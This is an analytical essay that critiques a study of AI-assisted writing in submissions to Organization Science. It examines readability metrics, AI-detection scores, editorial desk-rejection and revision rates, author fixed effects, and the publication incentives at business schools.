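Gartenberg and colleagues write that "writing quality has declined" since ChatGPT's release and that AI-generated writing accounts for nearly all of the decline. Harder-to-read papers would add to the burden on editors, who already have more papers to handle. The evidence for the decline is nine scores that a computer program calculated from the text of each abstract. The researchers did not have anyone grade the abstracts, so the finding depends on how well the scores measure writing quality.

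### The nine measures

The editors rely most on Flesch Reading Ease, a formula from 1948 that combines two averages:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Higher scores mean easier text, and anything below 30 counts as very difficult. Even a slight shift towards longer words has a large effect on the score. An abstract with 25 words a sentence and 2.0 syllables a word scores 206.8 − 25.4 − 169.2, or about 12. With 2.1 syllables a word, which is one extra syllable in every ten words, it scores about 4. Lowering the score as much through sentence length alone would take about eight more words a sentence.

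The score does not depend on what the words mean. "Organizational" lowers it because it has six syllables, although no reader of this journal would find the word difficult.

The table uses the definitions in Gartenberg and colleagues' appendix. The last column gives the direction of the difference in abstracts with higher AI scores.

| Measure | What it counts | With more AI writing |
|---|---|---|
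| Flesch Reading Ease | Words per sentence and syllables per word | Lower (harder) |
| Flesch–Kincaid Grade Level | The same two averages, converted into years of US schooling | Higher (harder) |
| Gunning Fog | Words per sentence and the share of words with three or more syllables | Higher (harder) |
| SMOG | Words with three or more syllables, relative to the number of sentences | Higher (harder) |
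| Nominalization | Nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "conceptualization", per sentence | More |
| Jargon | Share of words on a list of buzzwords and filler phrases, such as "synergy" and "utilize" | More |
| Passive voice | Share of sentences with a passive verb | Less |
| Hedging | Expressions such as "might" and "we suggest", per sentence | Less |
| Specificity | Points for numbers, statistics and named methods, minus points for vague words such as "various" | More |

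The first four measures all combine word length with sentence length in some way, so their agreement is closer to one finding than to four. An author who swaps short words for long ones will do worse on all of them.

The other five measures are rough because they look for particular words or word endings. The program identifies a passive verb by a form of "to be" followed by a word ending in -ed, -en or -t. Taken literally, that rule would count "is important" as passive. An abstract also earns specificity points for theory words such as "equilibrium", even if the author uses them vaguely.

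### What changed in the submissions

The average reading ease of abstracts hardly changed between 2013 and November 2022, then fell. It was 1.28 SD lower in January 2026 than in January 2021. This measurement does not depend on Pangram, because reading ease is calculated from the text alone.

The link between AI and harder-to-read abstracts depends on Pangram's AI scores. Across papers, those scores have a correlation of about −0.4 with reading ease. Squaring that gives 0.16, so differences in AI score account for only about 16% of the variation in reading ease.

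Abstracts in the higher AI-use bands scored much lower on average. On a scale where 0 is the average since 2013, abstracts submitted after ChatGPT's release averaged 0.04 in the 0–15% band, −0.33 in the 15–30% band, −0.61 in the 30–70% band and −1.27 above 70%.

Judging from these figures and the overall average in the appendix, the average before ChatGPT was roughly 0.13. Abstracts with little AI writing were therefore almost as readable after ChatGPT as abstracts had been before it. This is good evidence against a general change in academic fashion, which should have made those abstracts harder to read too.

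However, the band averages do not explain the whole 1.28 SD fall. Suppose that in early 2026 a third of abstracts showed little AI writing, a quarter scored above 70%, and the rest were split equally between the two middle bands. The first two shares are close to what readers have taken from the editors' chart. If each band kept its average readability, the overall average would be about −0.5, a little over 0.6 SD below the level before ChatGPT. That is about half the reported fall.

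Some of the remainder may be chance, because the 1.28 SD difference is between just two months. With around 100 papers in each, random variation could shift it by nearly 0.3 SD. The lowest score in the data is almost 13 SD below average, probably because the program failed to split an abstract into sentences. One such abstract among 100 would lower a month's average by 0.13 SD. But chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Abstracts within the bands probably also became harder to read between 2023 and 2026, perhaps because authors switched to newer models.

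AI-written abstracts did better on three of the style measures, with less passive voice, less hedging and more specific detail. Gartenberg and colleagues describe AI text as more direct and specific, but also harder to read. They add that less hedging could be a sign of overconfidence. Changing "may increase turnover" to "increases turnover", for example, makes a sentence clearer but possibly false. The gain in specificity could also reflect the kind of study, since quantitative papers score higher under the editors' definition and their authors may use AI more.

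### Comparing papers by the same author

Heavy users of AI might have written dense prose all along. To test this, the editors compared papers by the same author, using fixed effects.

An abstract with an AI score of 1 is 1.36 SD harder to read than one with a score of 0, or 1.11 SD harder when the regression includes author fixed effects. The difference falls to 0.95 SD when the regression also adjusts for the quarter of submission, and is 1.03 SD when the editors use only papers submitted after ChatGPT's release. The standard errors are all below 0.08, so chance is very unlikely to explain these results.

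Between 70% and 82% of the difference remains in a comparison of the same people, which suggests that weak writers' preference for AI is not the whole explanation. The estimates compare the two ends of the scale, and many authors will have changed less. For someone whose abstracts went from a score of 0.05 to 0.5, the predicted fall in reading ease is 0.4 to 0.5 SD.

An author listed on a paper may not have written its abstract, but the regression counts each paper once for every author. If a professor submits one paper with a student who writes without AI and another with a student who relies on it, the professor's record will show a fall in readability although nobody's writing has changed. The editors restricted their comparison of rejection decisions to first authors, who often do most of the writing, but did not restrict this regression in the same way. Only authors with at least two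 papers contribute to the estimate, which leaves out nearly half of the author–paper pairs.

Authors in a hurry could also be more likely both to use AI and to write prose that is harder to read. An experiment can rule out this explanation by giving AI a finished text to edit. Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, took 3,000 passages from papers on language technology published in 2022 and had GPT-3.5 improve them, using requests researchers commonly make. The edited versions contained longer words and words people typically learn later in life. The author and the research were the same in both versions, so the editing caused the change. Together with the editors' comparison, this makes AI the most likely cause of most of the difference in reading ease at *Organization Science*.

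### Readability and quality

Jana Thiel of EDHEC Business School objects in *In defense of more and better AI* (2026) that harder prose is not necessarily worse. She calls Flesch Reading Ease "a measure of Anglo-American readability preferences" and argues that it predicts how easily an argument will reach readers with those preferences. A scholar trained in the German philosophical tradition, she says, may score badly and still write something brilliant. Thiel also thinks the editors' own results support her, because AI-written abstracts were more specific and less passive yet scored lower on Flesch.

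Thiel is right that the Flesch formula can't measure the depth of an argument, and the editors would need to assess the papers' ideas to show that the research itself was worse. Her claim about culture is weaker because she lists linear arguments and active voice among the preferences that Flesch measures, and the formula counts neither.

The editors' data also suggest that cultural differences in reading ease are small. In the appendix by Gartenberg and colleagues, abstracts by non-native-English teams are 0.09 SD harder to read than those by other teams. The difference between human and fully AI-written abstracts by the same author is at least ten times as large. An author's education also doesn't change between papers, so it cannot explain why that author's AI-written abstracts are harder to read. However, the label for non-native-English teams is crude, and a 250-word abstract leaves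 little room for a different tradition of argument.

The editors had heard similar objections before publication and list several in a footnote. Readers suggested that the measures were poor proxies, that bad writing reflected on the authors and not on AI, or that AI helped only non-native speakers. The editors reply that "all traditional writing quality metrics" show a significant decline with the use of AI. They say the data conflict with a strong belief in their field that AI improves writing, and suggest that resolving this conflict may be outside the article's scope.

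This reply does not address the first suggestion. If word length is a poor proxy for quality, then so are all four readability formulas that penalize long words, and their agreement proves little. The claim also holds only for those formulas and the counts of jargon and nominalizations. The editors themselves report that AI-written abstracts did better on the other three measures.

*Easy is Overrated* quotes an essay in which the editors describe a different problem. They write that the new manuscripts look the same as ever, but the writing "feels weightless" and they find themselves puzzling over what the words mean. This problem is more serious than a shortage of short words, but Flesch Reading Ease can't detect it, because an empty sentence in plain words would score well.

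### Whether the formulas match readers' judgments

Research on academic texts gives little reason to treat a low Flesch score as a sign of poor work. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026) compared readability with research quality for articles that British universities had submitted to a national assessment, the Research Excellence Framework. For 3,000 health and life science articles, it used individual quality scores that Thelwall had estimated himself. The correlation between Flesch–Kincaid Grade Level and quality was 0.124 in clinical medicine, where articles with harder abstracts scored slightly better, and 0.037 in public health.

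When ChatGPT scored the same articles, the correlations rose to 0.329 and 0.218, so its scores seem to favor complex abstracts more than a human expert's do. The human correlations are so weak that an editor could learn almost nothing about an article's quality from its grade level. They also come from published articles, and editors and reviewers may already have removed the worst prose from those. At *Organization Science*, where the sample includes rejected submissions, those with easier abstracts were slightly less likely to be desk-rejected.

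Researchers can observe ease of reading more directly than quality of research. *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025) used people's eye movements to test how well readability scores predict reading ease. Widely used scores did poorly, and word length, word frequency and surprisal (how unexpected each word is in its context) each did better alone. This result counts against the Flesch formula but gives some support to the editors' conclusion, provided that longer words caused the fall in their scores. The editors do not publish word length and sentence length separately, so readers cannot check whether longer words were the cause.

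A study of reader preferences complicates the editors' case. Miletić and Falk showed 20 language technology researchers pairs of passages, each with a human original and GPT-3.5's edit of it, and collected two ratings for each of 200 pairs. On a scale from −2 (strong preference for the AI version) to 2 (strong preference for the original), the average for clarity was −0.44, so the raters on average found the AI versions clearer, even though the edits had lengthened the words. They also found the AI versions more exciting, but had no clear preference on trustworthiness.

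Human authors had already worked out the content of the paragraphs, and some of the requests to GPT-3.5 asked for clearer text. Neither is true when an author has a chatbot draft a whole paper from notes. The raters also read only single paragraphs, which may be too short for anyone to notice that the prose is empty or repetitive. In interviews after the test, five participants spoke mostly negatively about AI writing, although the ratings as a whole favoured it. The test is still the most direct evidence on the question, and it contradicts the assumption that text with a lower readability score is worse to read.

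### Readability in other scientific writing

Reading ease has also fallen outside *Organization Science*. Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, analysed about 639,000 preprint abstracts from artificial intelligence, statistics, quantitative biology and medicine, up to April 2026. They tested whether the trend in each field changed after November 2022. In all four fields, reading difficulty rose faster after that date than before. The yearly rise in Flesch–Kincaid Grade Level increased by 0.54 grades in artificial intelligence, but by only 0.17 in medicine.

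Longer words explain most of the change in grade level. Syllables per word account for 80% to 94% of it in the three non-medical fields and 54% in medicine. Sentence length contributed little, and in medicine it moved in the opposite direction. Sentence grammar became somewhat simpler, with fewer layers of nested clauses and phrases. Hubarava and Ineichen warn that the timing does not prove that AI caused the change, and that only studies of readers can show whether people find the new abstracts harder to read.

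Average word length can also rise when authors drop short words. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a major conference on human–computer interaction, gives the example of "adaptation of the user interface" becoming "user interface adaptation". The change raises the average from 2.2 syllables per word to 3.0, so the Flesch formula scores the second phrase as much harder to read, although it contains no new words. It may be harder, since the reader has to work out how three nouns relate, but a reader who knows the term will hardly notice.

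The average Flesch score of the conference's papers had fallen to 18.68 by 2026. But the organizers removed page limits in 2021, and *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* cannot separate the effect of that decision from the effect of AI.

In some fields, readability began falling long before chatbots. Flesch scores for abstracts at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, fell from about 24 in 1987 to about 13 in 2024, according to *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026). Anyone comparing 2022 with 2024 in such a field would wrongly attribute part of an older trend to AI. That mistake is less likely at *Organization Science*, where readability was flat before November 2022.

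Several studies report the decline as a percentage. *Examining Linguistic Shifts in Academic Writing* (2025) found that the scores of preprint abstracts fell by 5.6% from 2022 to 2023. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025) found a drop of more than 25% in business and computer science papers between 2020 and 2024. Such percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of the Flesch scale is arbitrary. An eight-point fall reflects the same change in the text at any starting score, but it is a 67% drop from 12 and a 13% drop from 60.

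Studies that estimate AI use in each text are closer to the editors' design. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) found that abstracts with more AI involvement were harder to read by the Flesch formula, both in US federal grant proposals and in the grants that won funding.

### Newer models

The submissions in the editors' data date from February 2026 or earlier, and newer models have since replaced the ones authors used to write them. Gartenberg and colleagues accept that better models could change their results and say such studies should be repeated often. The preprint abstracts that Hubarava and Ineichen examined extend only two months further, and word length was still rising in them.

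Evidence on the newer models concerns style. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, studied the phrase "rather than", which authors often use to reject an alternative that nobody had proposed. It was about seven times as common in language technology papers in 2026 as in 2019. They also had AI models write whole papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones. For papers from 2019, the phrase appeared 0.11 times per 1,000 words in the human originals, 0.08 times in the versions by GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and 1.98 times in those by GPT-6 Sol. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 used it less often, but it appeared in nearly every paper they wrote.

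Two experienced researchers then judged examples without knowing which papers they came from. They found almost none of the 2019 examples annoying, but about one in ten of those from 2026. They seldom agreed on which examples were annoying, and both had co-written the study and expected the recent ones to annoy them more. Zamaraeva and colleagues nevertheless estimate that about half of the 2026 papers contain a use that would annoy each judge.

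These results show that a model can acquire a habit that irritates expert readers but that readability formulas would not detect. "Rather than" has three syllables in two words, a lower average than most academic prose, so adding the phrase to the 25-word sentences in the earlier example would raise the Flesch score by about one point. The results do not show whether the newer models also choose longer words.

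## How AI-written papers fared with editors

Editors judge a paper's ideas, which readability formulas can't measure, so their decisions are better evidence of whether papers with more AI writing were weaker as research. Gartenberg and colleagues compared the AI scores of abstracts submitted after ChatGPT's release with editors' decisions on the papers.

| AI-use band | Papers | Desk-rejected | Invited to revise and resubmit |
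|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 2,754 | 1,204 (43.7%) | 329 (11.9%) |
| 15–30% | 771 | 300 (38.9%) | 101 (13.1%) |
| 30–70% | 717 | 407 (56.8%) | 40 (5.6%) |
| Above 70% | 473 | 329 (69.6%) | 15 (3.2%) |

Editors rejected seven in ten heavily AI-written papers without consulting reviewers, compared with fewer than half of the papers with little AI writing. The table's last column counts invitations to revise, which went to 3.2% of high-AI papers and 12% of low-AI ones. *Easy is Overrated* mistakenly reports these figures as acceptance rates, but some papers are rejected after revision. About 10% of all the papers in the table received an invitation, while the journal's acceptance rate in mid-2024 was about 8%, according to Organization Science.

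Papers in the 15–30% band did slightly better than papers with little AI writing. The editors say the difference in invitations, 13.1% against 11.9%, could be chance. They do not test the difference in desk rejections, which is harder to attribute to chance at 4.8 percentage points, or about 2.4 standard errors. This does not mean that light use of AI helps. Some abstracts in this band contain no AI writing. The appendix by Gartenberg and colleagues also shows that teams with more past submissions to the journal were slightly more likely to be in this band, and experienced authors may write papers that suit the journal.

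Desk rejection also became more common for papers with little AI writing. Judging from the sample sizes in the editors' regressions, the journal desk-rejected about a third of all submissions before ChatGPT, compared with 43.7% of those in the lowest band afterwards. Editors may have become stricter as submissions grew, or the papers may have changed in ways not visible in their abstracts. Papers with high AI scores arrived later on average, so a fair comparison has to account for submission date.

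### The 30% line

Editors desk-rejected 736 of the 1,190 papers above the 30% line (62%) and 1,504 of the 3,525 below it (43%), a gap of 19 percentage points and a relative increase of 45%. These figures come from Gartenberg and colleagues' own counts, but they write that desk rejection rates were "nearly 30 percentage points higher" above the line, a relative increase of 60–80%.

The sentence refers to every paper above 30%, but it seems to describe only those above 70%. The 69.6% rate for these heavily AI-written papers is 59% (26 points) higher than the rate in the 0–15% band and 79% (31 points) higher than the rate in the 15–30% band. Gartenberg and colleagues left the sentence unchanged in the final version, which appeared in the journal's third issue of 2026.

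The editors also call the 30% line "a sharp divide". Thiel objects that the divide could partly be an artifact of where they drew the line, and four bands are too few to tell. Desk rejections might jump at 30% or climb gradually from there to the top of the scale, and the band averages would look much the same. The editors' simplest regression, which assumes a steady climb, predicts a desk rejection rate of about 53% at a score of 0.467, the average for the abstracts they sampled from the 30–70% band. The actual rate in that band was 56.8%. The editors do not publish a chart of desk rejections against the score itself, which would show whether there is a jump.

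Evidence from AI conferences suggests that the amount of AI writing at which papers start to do worse may differ between venues. *MELD* (2026), which introduces another detector of AI text, divided conference papers into ten equal groups by their abstracts' scores. Acceptance rates were roughly flat across nine of the groups and lower only in the highest-scoring one. At *Organization Science*, the heavily AI-written papers also make up a tenth of submissions since ChatGPT, but papers in the 30–70% band, the next 15%, did worse than average too.

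### Papers still waiting for a decision

In the editors' table, overall rejection rates differ much less across bands than desk rejection rates do. The overall rate is 84.6% for papers with little AI writing and 87.1% for heavily AI-written ones. The difference is smaller mainly because many papers had no decision yet, and the table counts them in the total but not among the rejections.

Subtracting the rejections and invitations from the number of papers that got past the desk leaves 249 papers without an outcome.

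| AI-use band | Past the desk | Rejected after review | Invited to revise | No outcome | Invited, as a share of those with an outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 1,550 | 1,124 | 329 | 97 (6%) | 23% |
| 15–30% | 471 | 312 | 101 | 58 (12%) | 24% |
| 30–70% | 310 | 222 | 40 | 48 (15%) | 15% |
| Above 70% | 144 | 83 | 15 | 46 (32%) | 15% |

Most of the 249 papers without an outcome were probably still under review. The journal sent about 63 papers a month to reviewers after ChatGPT's release, and Pierce reported that decisions on such papers took an average of 72 days in 2024. At that pace, about 150 papers would be under review at any time. The number was probably higher by early 2026, when submissions were well above average. The rest may include papers that no editor had read yet, because the editors counted every paper they had not desk-rejected as "sent to review". Heavily AI-written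 papers are the most likely to lack an outcome because many of them arrived in the last few months of the data.

Some papers had no outcome yet, which makes the difference in invitations to revise look larger than it is. In the published figures, papers with little AI writing were 3.7 times as likely as heavily AI-written ones to get an invitation. If the papers without an outcome eventually do as well as others with similar amounts of AI writing, the invitation rates will be about 12.7% and 4.7%, a ratio of 2.7. Desk rejection accounts for more of that difference than peer review does. Papers with little AI writing were 1.9 times as likely to avoid desk rejection, and among papers sent to reviewers, they were 1.5 times as likely to receive an invitation.

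The 15% figure for heavily AI-written papers comes from only 15 invitations among 98 decisions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 23%. Combining the bands gives firmer evidence. Of the 360 papers above the 30% line that had an outcome, 55 (15%) received an invitation, compared with 430 of 1,866 (23%) below it. This difference of about eight percentage points is more than three times its standard error.

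The editors of Organization Science refer to their "near-universal rejection rates of AI-driven writing". The same estimate puts the first-round failure rate at about 95% for heavily AI-written papers, which is close to universal, but the rate is also high, about 87%, for papers with little AI writing. The editors' later essay describes AI-written papers as "overwhelmingly desk-rejected". That is fair for papers above 70%, but editors sent more than two-fifths of those in the 30–70% band to reviewers.

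### What else predicts a desk rejection

Comparing the bands doesn't account for other differences between papers, so Gartenberg and colleagues also ran a series of regressions on desk rejection. They added one or two characteristics at a time to see how much of the link with the AI score remained.

In the simplest regression, which includes only the AI score and readability, the coefficient on the AI score is 0.299. (The article's text gives a coefficient of 0.293 and a baseline of 0.399, where the table has 0.299 and 0.385. The figures in the text are perhaps left over from an earlier draft.) Comparing only papers submitted in the same quarter reduces the coefficient to 0.266, so the later arrival of papers with high AI scores explains only a small part of the difference.

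Readability would account for only three or four points of the 26-point gap in desk rejection rates between heavily AI-written papers and those with little AI writing. The heavily AI-written abstracts were about 1.3 SD harder to read, and an abstract that is 1 SD easier to read has a desk rejection risk 2.7 points lower. Editors also let through many papers that were hard to read. Heavily AI-written papers that avoided desk rejection had an average readability of −1.09, compared with −1.27 for all heavily AI-written papers.

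The editors conclude that the papers had quality problems that an editor notices on reading but that their data do not capture. This is plausible because deputy and senior editors had no AI scores when they made these decisions, and judging the substance of papers is their job. But a desk rejection can also mean that the topic doesn't suit the journal or that the methods are unfamiliar.

Editors might also have recognized the AI writing and judged the paper more harshly for it. Gartenberg and colleagues think this unlikely given the years they studied. That is convincing for 2023, but less so for early 2026, when about a quarter of abstracts were heavily AI-written and the journal had a task force on the subject. In a comment under *Easy is Overrated*, a former journal editor called most AI-produced papers "still very obvious". If some editors rejected papers for sounding like a chatbot,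 those rejections are weak evidence of the quality of the research.

The AI score is also a poor predictor of whether any one paper will be desk-rejected. Together with readability, it accounts for only 3.4% of the variation in desk rejections. Adding the quarter of submission raises this to 5.8%, and adding whether all of a paper's authors work outside the main English-speaking countries raises it to 15.4%.

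### Non-native-English teams

Non-native-English teams used AI more than other teams. According to the appendix by Gartenberg and colleagues, these teams' abstracts were 7.9 percentage points less likely to score in the 0–15% band and 4.2 points more likely to score above 70%. About 5% of other teams' abstracts have scored above 70% since 2021, so the rate for non-native-English teams was nearly twice as high.

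Editors also desk-rejected papers from non-native-English teams far more often than papers from other teams. The coefficient for non-native-English teams is 0.322, larger than the coefficient for the AI score in the same regression. At an AI score of 0, the predicted desk rejection rate is about 60% for non-native-English teams and 28% for other teams. At a score of 1, the rates are 79% and 47%.

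These teams have higher AI scores and more rejections, so leaving them out of the regression makes AI writing look more harmful than it is. Including them reduces the coefficient on the AI score by about 30%, from 0.266 to 0.187. Adding fixed effects for the handling editor barely changes it (0.188), so the result doesn't come from papers with high AI scores going to stricter editors.

The editors list several possible reasons for the gap between teams, including topic, theoretical framing, methods and writing style. Thiel thinks they should have examined the gap further. In her view, many non-native authors write correct English but build their arguments in ways that Anglo-American readers don't expect, and a chatbot that translates the sentences doesn't change that structure. Bias may also play a part, since editors, unlike reviewers, can see where authors work, and the gap is only about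 eight points among papers that reach reviewers. However, the gap should shrink at that stage even without bias, because editors have already removed the papers they considered weakest.

The editors tested whether AI helped non-native-English teams by checking if the link between AI score and desk rejection was weaker for them than for other teams. The difference was −0.006, with a standard error of 0.044. Papers with more AI writing did about equally badly in both groups, and the editors conclude that non-native-English teams got little benefit from using AI.

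That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. Suppose a team with poor English has a 75% risk of desk rejection, and AI reduces it to 65%. A team with better English writes without AI and has a 55% risk. AI helped the first team, but the data would still show a higher risk for the paper with more AI writing. If AI writing helped, the gap in desk rejection rates between non-native-English teams and others should have narrowed after ChatGPT's release. The editors could have checked this, but they publish no such comparison.

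The editors also claim, with even less support, that new entrants to the field are among the heaviest users of AI and do not benefit from it. In their appendix, teams with one standard deviation more past submissions have an average AI score only 0.003 lower, and none of the published regressions tests whether AI affects newcomers' chances of rejection.

### Decisions after review

Among the 3,801 papers that passed desk review, including those submitted before ChatGPT, higher AI scores are still associated with more rejections, but the link is weaker. The coefficient is 0.086, or 0.075 once the regression includes non-native-English teams. That is 60% below the corresponding figure for desk rejection.

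A weaker link makes sense if editors had already removed the worst papers in every band. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) reports a similar result for ICLR, a large machine learning conference. Reviewers' ratings of accepted papers did not differ significantly between those written with AI help and the others. However, papers in the AI group accounted for only 96 of the 8,706 reviews in 2024 and 349 of the 14,884 in 2025.

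The sample of 3,801 also seems to include the papers without an outcome, counted as not rejected, which probably makes the coefficient somewhat too low. But the problem is limited because the regression compares papers from the same quarter, which have had about the same time to receive a decision.

As a paper's AI score goes from 0 to 1, the predicted rate of rejection after review falls by 3.5 points for non-native-English teams and rises by 10.8 points for other teams. This 14.3-point difference is a little over twice its standard error, so chance is a possible but unlikely explanation.

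Gartenberg and colleagues say this does not mean that AI helped these teams, only that they were "not doubly hurt". This is reasonable, because a fall of 3.5 points is small and they do not publish its standard error. But it is hard to reconcile with their introduction, where they say that using AI for writing may hurt these teams. The published results show signs of harm only in desk rejections, where the penalty was no larger than for other teams.

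### Papers by the same author

In all of these comparisons, researchers who rely on AI may differ from those who do not in skill, training, topic or available time, and editors might have rejected their papers anyway. The appendix addresses this with author fixed effects, using 2,447 papers by first authors who had submitted at least twice.

| Outcome | AI score coefficient without author fixed effects | With author fixed effects |
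|---|---|---|
| Desk rejection | 0.252 (standard error 0.041) | 0.055 (0.058) |
| Rejection at either stage | 0.139 (0.024) | 0.038 (0.032) |
| Rejection after review | 0.169 (0.065) | 0.101 (0.102) |

Without author fixed effects, a fully AI-written abstract is associated with a desk rejection risk 25 percentage points higher. Among papers by the same author, the difference is 5.5 points, which is less than its standard error. None of the three coefficients in the last column is statistically significant.

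Thiel writes that this result could have been an alternative headline. The editors' article gives it one sentence and a footnote. She concludes that the effect of AI on rejection is "entirely about who uses AI heavily", and that measures to reduce AI use may therefore miss the main cause.

She is right that differences between authors seem to explain most of the gap, nearly four-fifths of it on the best estimate, but "entirely" goes too far. The difference that remains among papers by the same author is estimated at 0.055, and two standard errors either side give a range from −0.06 to 0.17. At the upper end, two-thirds of the original difference would remain, while at the lower end authors would do slightly better with AI than without it.

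The estimate is imprecise partly because many of the 2,447 papers contribute little to it. An author who submitted two papers in 2021 has two scores close to zero, and comparing them shows nothing about AI. An abstract's score is also only a rough measure of the AI writing in the whole paper, and error makes up more of the variation in scores once the regression removes lasting differences between authors. This error pushes the coefficient towards zero even if AI writing does harm a paper's chances.

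The estimate could also be biased in either direction. An author may save AI for weaker papers, and then even 0.055 would overstate the harm. Or an author may learn from an early rejection and write a better second paper while also using more AI, which would hide some of the harm.

Gartenberg and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor results above the 30% line. Authors with weak manuscripts may turn to AI as a last resort, or they may accept its output with little scrutiny, which the editors, following Shaw and Nave, call "cognitive surrender". If either were common among authors who use AI for only some of their papers, those papers should do clearly worse than their other work. The author comparison shows little sign of that but is too imprecise to rule it out.

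The editors acknowledge in the footnote that they cannot separate the effect of AI from the quality of the authors' papers, or from possible bias based on who the authors are. They add that the consequence for the journal is similar whichever explanation is right, since it receives too many AI-written submissions. This is true of the workload, because a weak paper takes up an editor's time whether AI made it weak or only made it quicker to write.

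The article advises authors to consider the ethics of submitting AI-generated work and refers to "our evidence that AI-generated writing is making papers worse." Abstracts by the same author are harder to read when AI writes them, but a drop of one standard deviation in readability raises the risk of desk rejection by only two or three percentage points. The editors' decisions do not show that AI made the research itself worse. They are also weak evidence that AI writing brings authors no benefit, because the range of estimates includes a modest benefit.

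### What reached print

Gartenberg and colleagues also scored the abstracts of articles the journal had published, which they took from OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly works. The vast majority scored below 15%, and a few scored between 15% and 30%. The editors find this reassuring and see it as a sign of how much effort goes into removing weak papers.

The delay between submission and publication probably explains part of the result. Review and revision take many months, so many articles published by early 2026 were submitted in years when AI writing was rarer. Authors may also have rewritten their abstracts during revision, which would lower the score of a paper that started out with a lot of AI writing.

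The journal's invitations to revise suggest that more AI writing could appear in print later. Of the 485 papers invited since ChatGPT's release, 55 (about one in nine) had abstracts above the 30% line. If these papers do as well as the others in later rounds, the same share of future articles will have started with abstracts above that line. Readers may not be able to tell from the final text.

### Where the rejected papers went

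The editors checked whether the papers that *Organization Science* had rejected had appeared elsewhere. They found few in journals, conference proceedings or preprint collections, and suggest that many were still under review at other journals.

The editors contradict themselves about the results. They first say that papers scoring below 15% for AI writing were the most likely to be published in any journal. Two sentences later, they say that papers scoring above 70% were the most likely, at 1.9% against 0.8%. WashU repeated only the first claim, which favors papers with little AI writing. The editors may have confused counts with rates. Their chart shows counts, and the lowest band has ten times as many rejected papers, so it can have the most publications but a lower publication rate.

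Both rates are based on very few published papers. The 1.9% is about eight of 412 rejected papers, and the 0.8% is about 33 of 4,180. At the lower rate, about three heavily AI-written papers would have been published instead of eight. The difference could disappear if the search missed a few papers or matched them to the wrong article.

The two groups also had different amounts of time to find another journal. Only 2,328 of the first-round rejections in the lowest band came after ChatGPT's release, so most of the other 1,850 or so papers in that group must be older. Heavily AI-written papers are nearly all recent, yet their publication rate was at least as high as the lowest band's. Their authors may have resubmitted elsewhere sooner or chosen less selective journals. The editors found none of these papers in a selective journal, while some papers from the lowest band reached the leading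 journals in the field. With only eight published papers, that difference could also be due to chance.

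## Whether publication incentives drive AI use

Editors desk-rejected seven in ten heavily AI-written papers, so most authors who submitted one gained nothing from it. Gartenberg and colleagues suggest that researchers keep submitting such papers partly because business schools reward them for the number of articles they publish in certain journals. If so, AI should have increased submissions most at the schools with the strongest rewards, and the editors compared schools to test this.

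### How business schools reward publication

Hasan Pirkul, the dean of the business school at UT Dallas, started the UTD ranking with a colleague in 2005 so that schools could compare their research output, according to Mahajan-Bansal's *Do we really need another B-school ranking?* (2011). The first edition covered 22 journals, two fewer than today's. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology promptly publicized its position in the ranking (HKUST, 2005). Under UT Dallas' *Research Rankings Overview*, each article is worth one point, split among its authors' schools. If two of an article's three authors work at the same school, that school gets two-thirds of a point. The ranking adds up each school's points over five years.

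Schools turn such lists into rules for their own staff. Baruch College's *Guidelines for Tenure and Promotion to Associate Professor* (2024) ask candidates in management for three articles in top-quality journals, plus either at least one more in those journals or two or three in others. At least two of the first three should be in journals on the UTD list or the FT50, a similar list from the *Financial Times*. UT Tyler's *Soules College of Business Tenure and Promotion Policy*, which says it values quality over quantity, lets two articles in its highest category replace four in the next.

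Some rules give professors credit for papers before publication. When Baruch decides whether to renew a junior professor's contract, it also considers new submissions and papers that are ready to submit. The University of North Texas' *Merit, Promotion, Tenure, and Workload Guidelines* (2025) count an invitation to revise and resubmit towards a management professor's annual rating.

Other schools pay for articles directly. The University of Texas at El Paso's *Incentive Program for Research on U.S.–Mexico Trade and Commerce* offers $7,500, which authors can take as salary, for an article in a UTD-list journal and $1,000 for one in its lowest category. Bowling Green State University's *Faculty Professional Development Research Incentive Program* (2025) offers $5,000 in research funds or a lighter teaching load for an article in a UTD-list or FT50 journal. *Study reveals 'cash for papers' rewards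 in China* (Banks, 2017) reports that Quan, Chen and Shu found 168 cash reward policies at 100 Chinese universities between 1999 and 2016, with payments from $30 to $165,000 a paper.

The effect of publishing on pay can be much larger than any of the American bonuses. Lowry, Bradley and colleagues (2025) estimate in *What are we paid for?* that an article in a top-tier journal is worth $116,000 to a business school professor. A second-tier article is worth a third as much, and articles in other journals have no effect on pay.

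In their later essay for Organization Science, the editors explain why universities rely on publication counts. Few members of a promotion committee can judge work outside their own specialty, and the case then goes to provosts and presidents who know even less about the field, but all of them can compare two numbers. The editors think this worked tolerably well when a top article took years to produce, because the count then gave some indication of quality.

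### Why cheaper writing should matter more at some schools

An author has a reason to write a paper if the chance of acceptance multiplied by the reward exceeds the cost of the work. Suppose a weak paper has a 2% chance of acceptance and takes 100 hours, and its author values an hour at $50. The work costs $5,000. If acceptance is worth $116,000, the expected reward is $2,320, so the paper isn't worth writing. If AI cuts the work to 40 hours, the cost falls to $2,000 and the paper becomes worth writing. At a school where acceptance is worth $40,000, the expected reward is $800, so the paper isn't worth writing even with AI.

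Faster writing therefore adds more papers at the first school. But the prediction depends on how much time is saved. If the paper took only ten hours, it would be worth writing at both schools, and the difference between them would disappear.

### The comparison of schools

The editors had no record of each school's rewards for publishing, so they inferred them from its publications. They calculated each school's average number of articles a year in UTD-list journals from 1990 to 2004 and from 2005 to 2020, and called a school a UTD Responder if its increase was above the median. They then matched each Responder with a non-Responder that had published about as much before 2005, producing 48 pairs. The classification uses no data after 2020, so AI could not have influenced it.

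For each school and month, they counted first submissions to *Organization Science* and estimated this equation:

Yₛₜ = αₛ + γₜ + β(Responderₛ × PostChatGPTₜ) + εₛₜ

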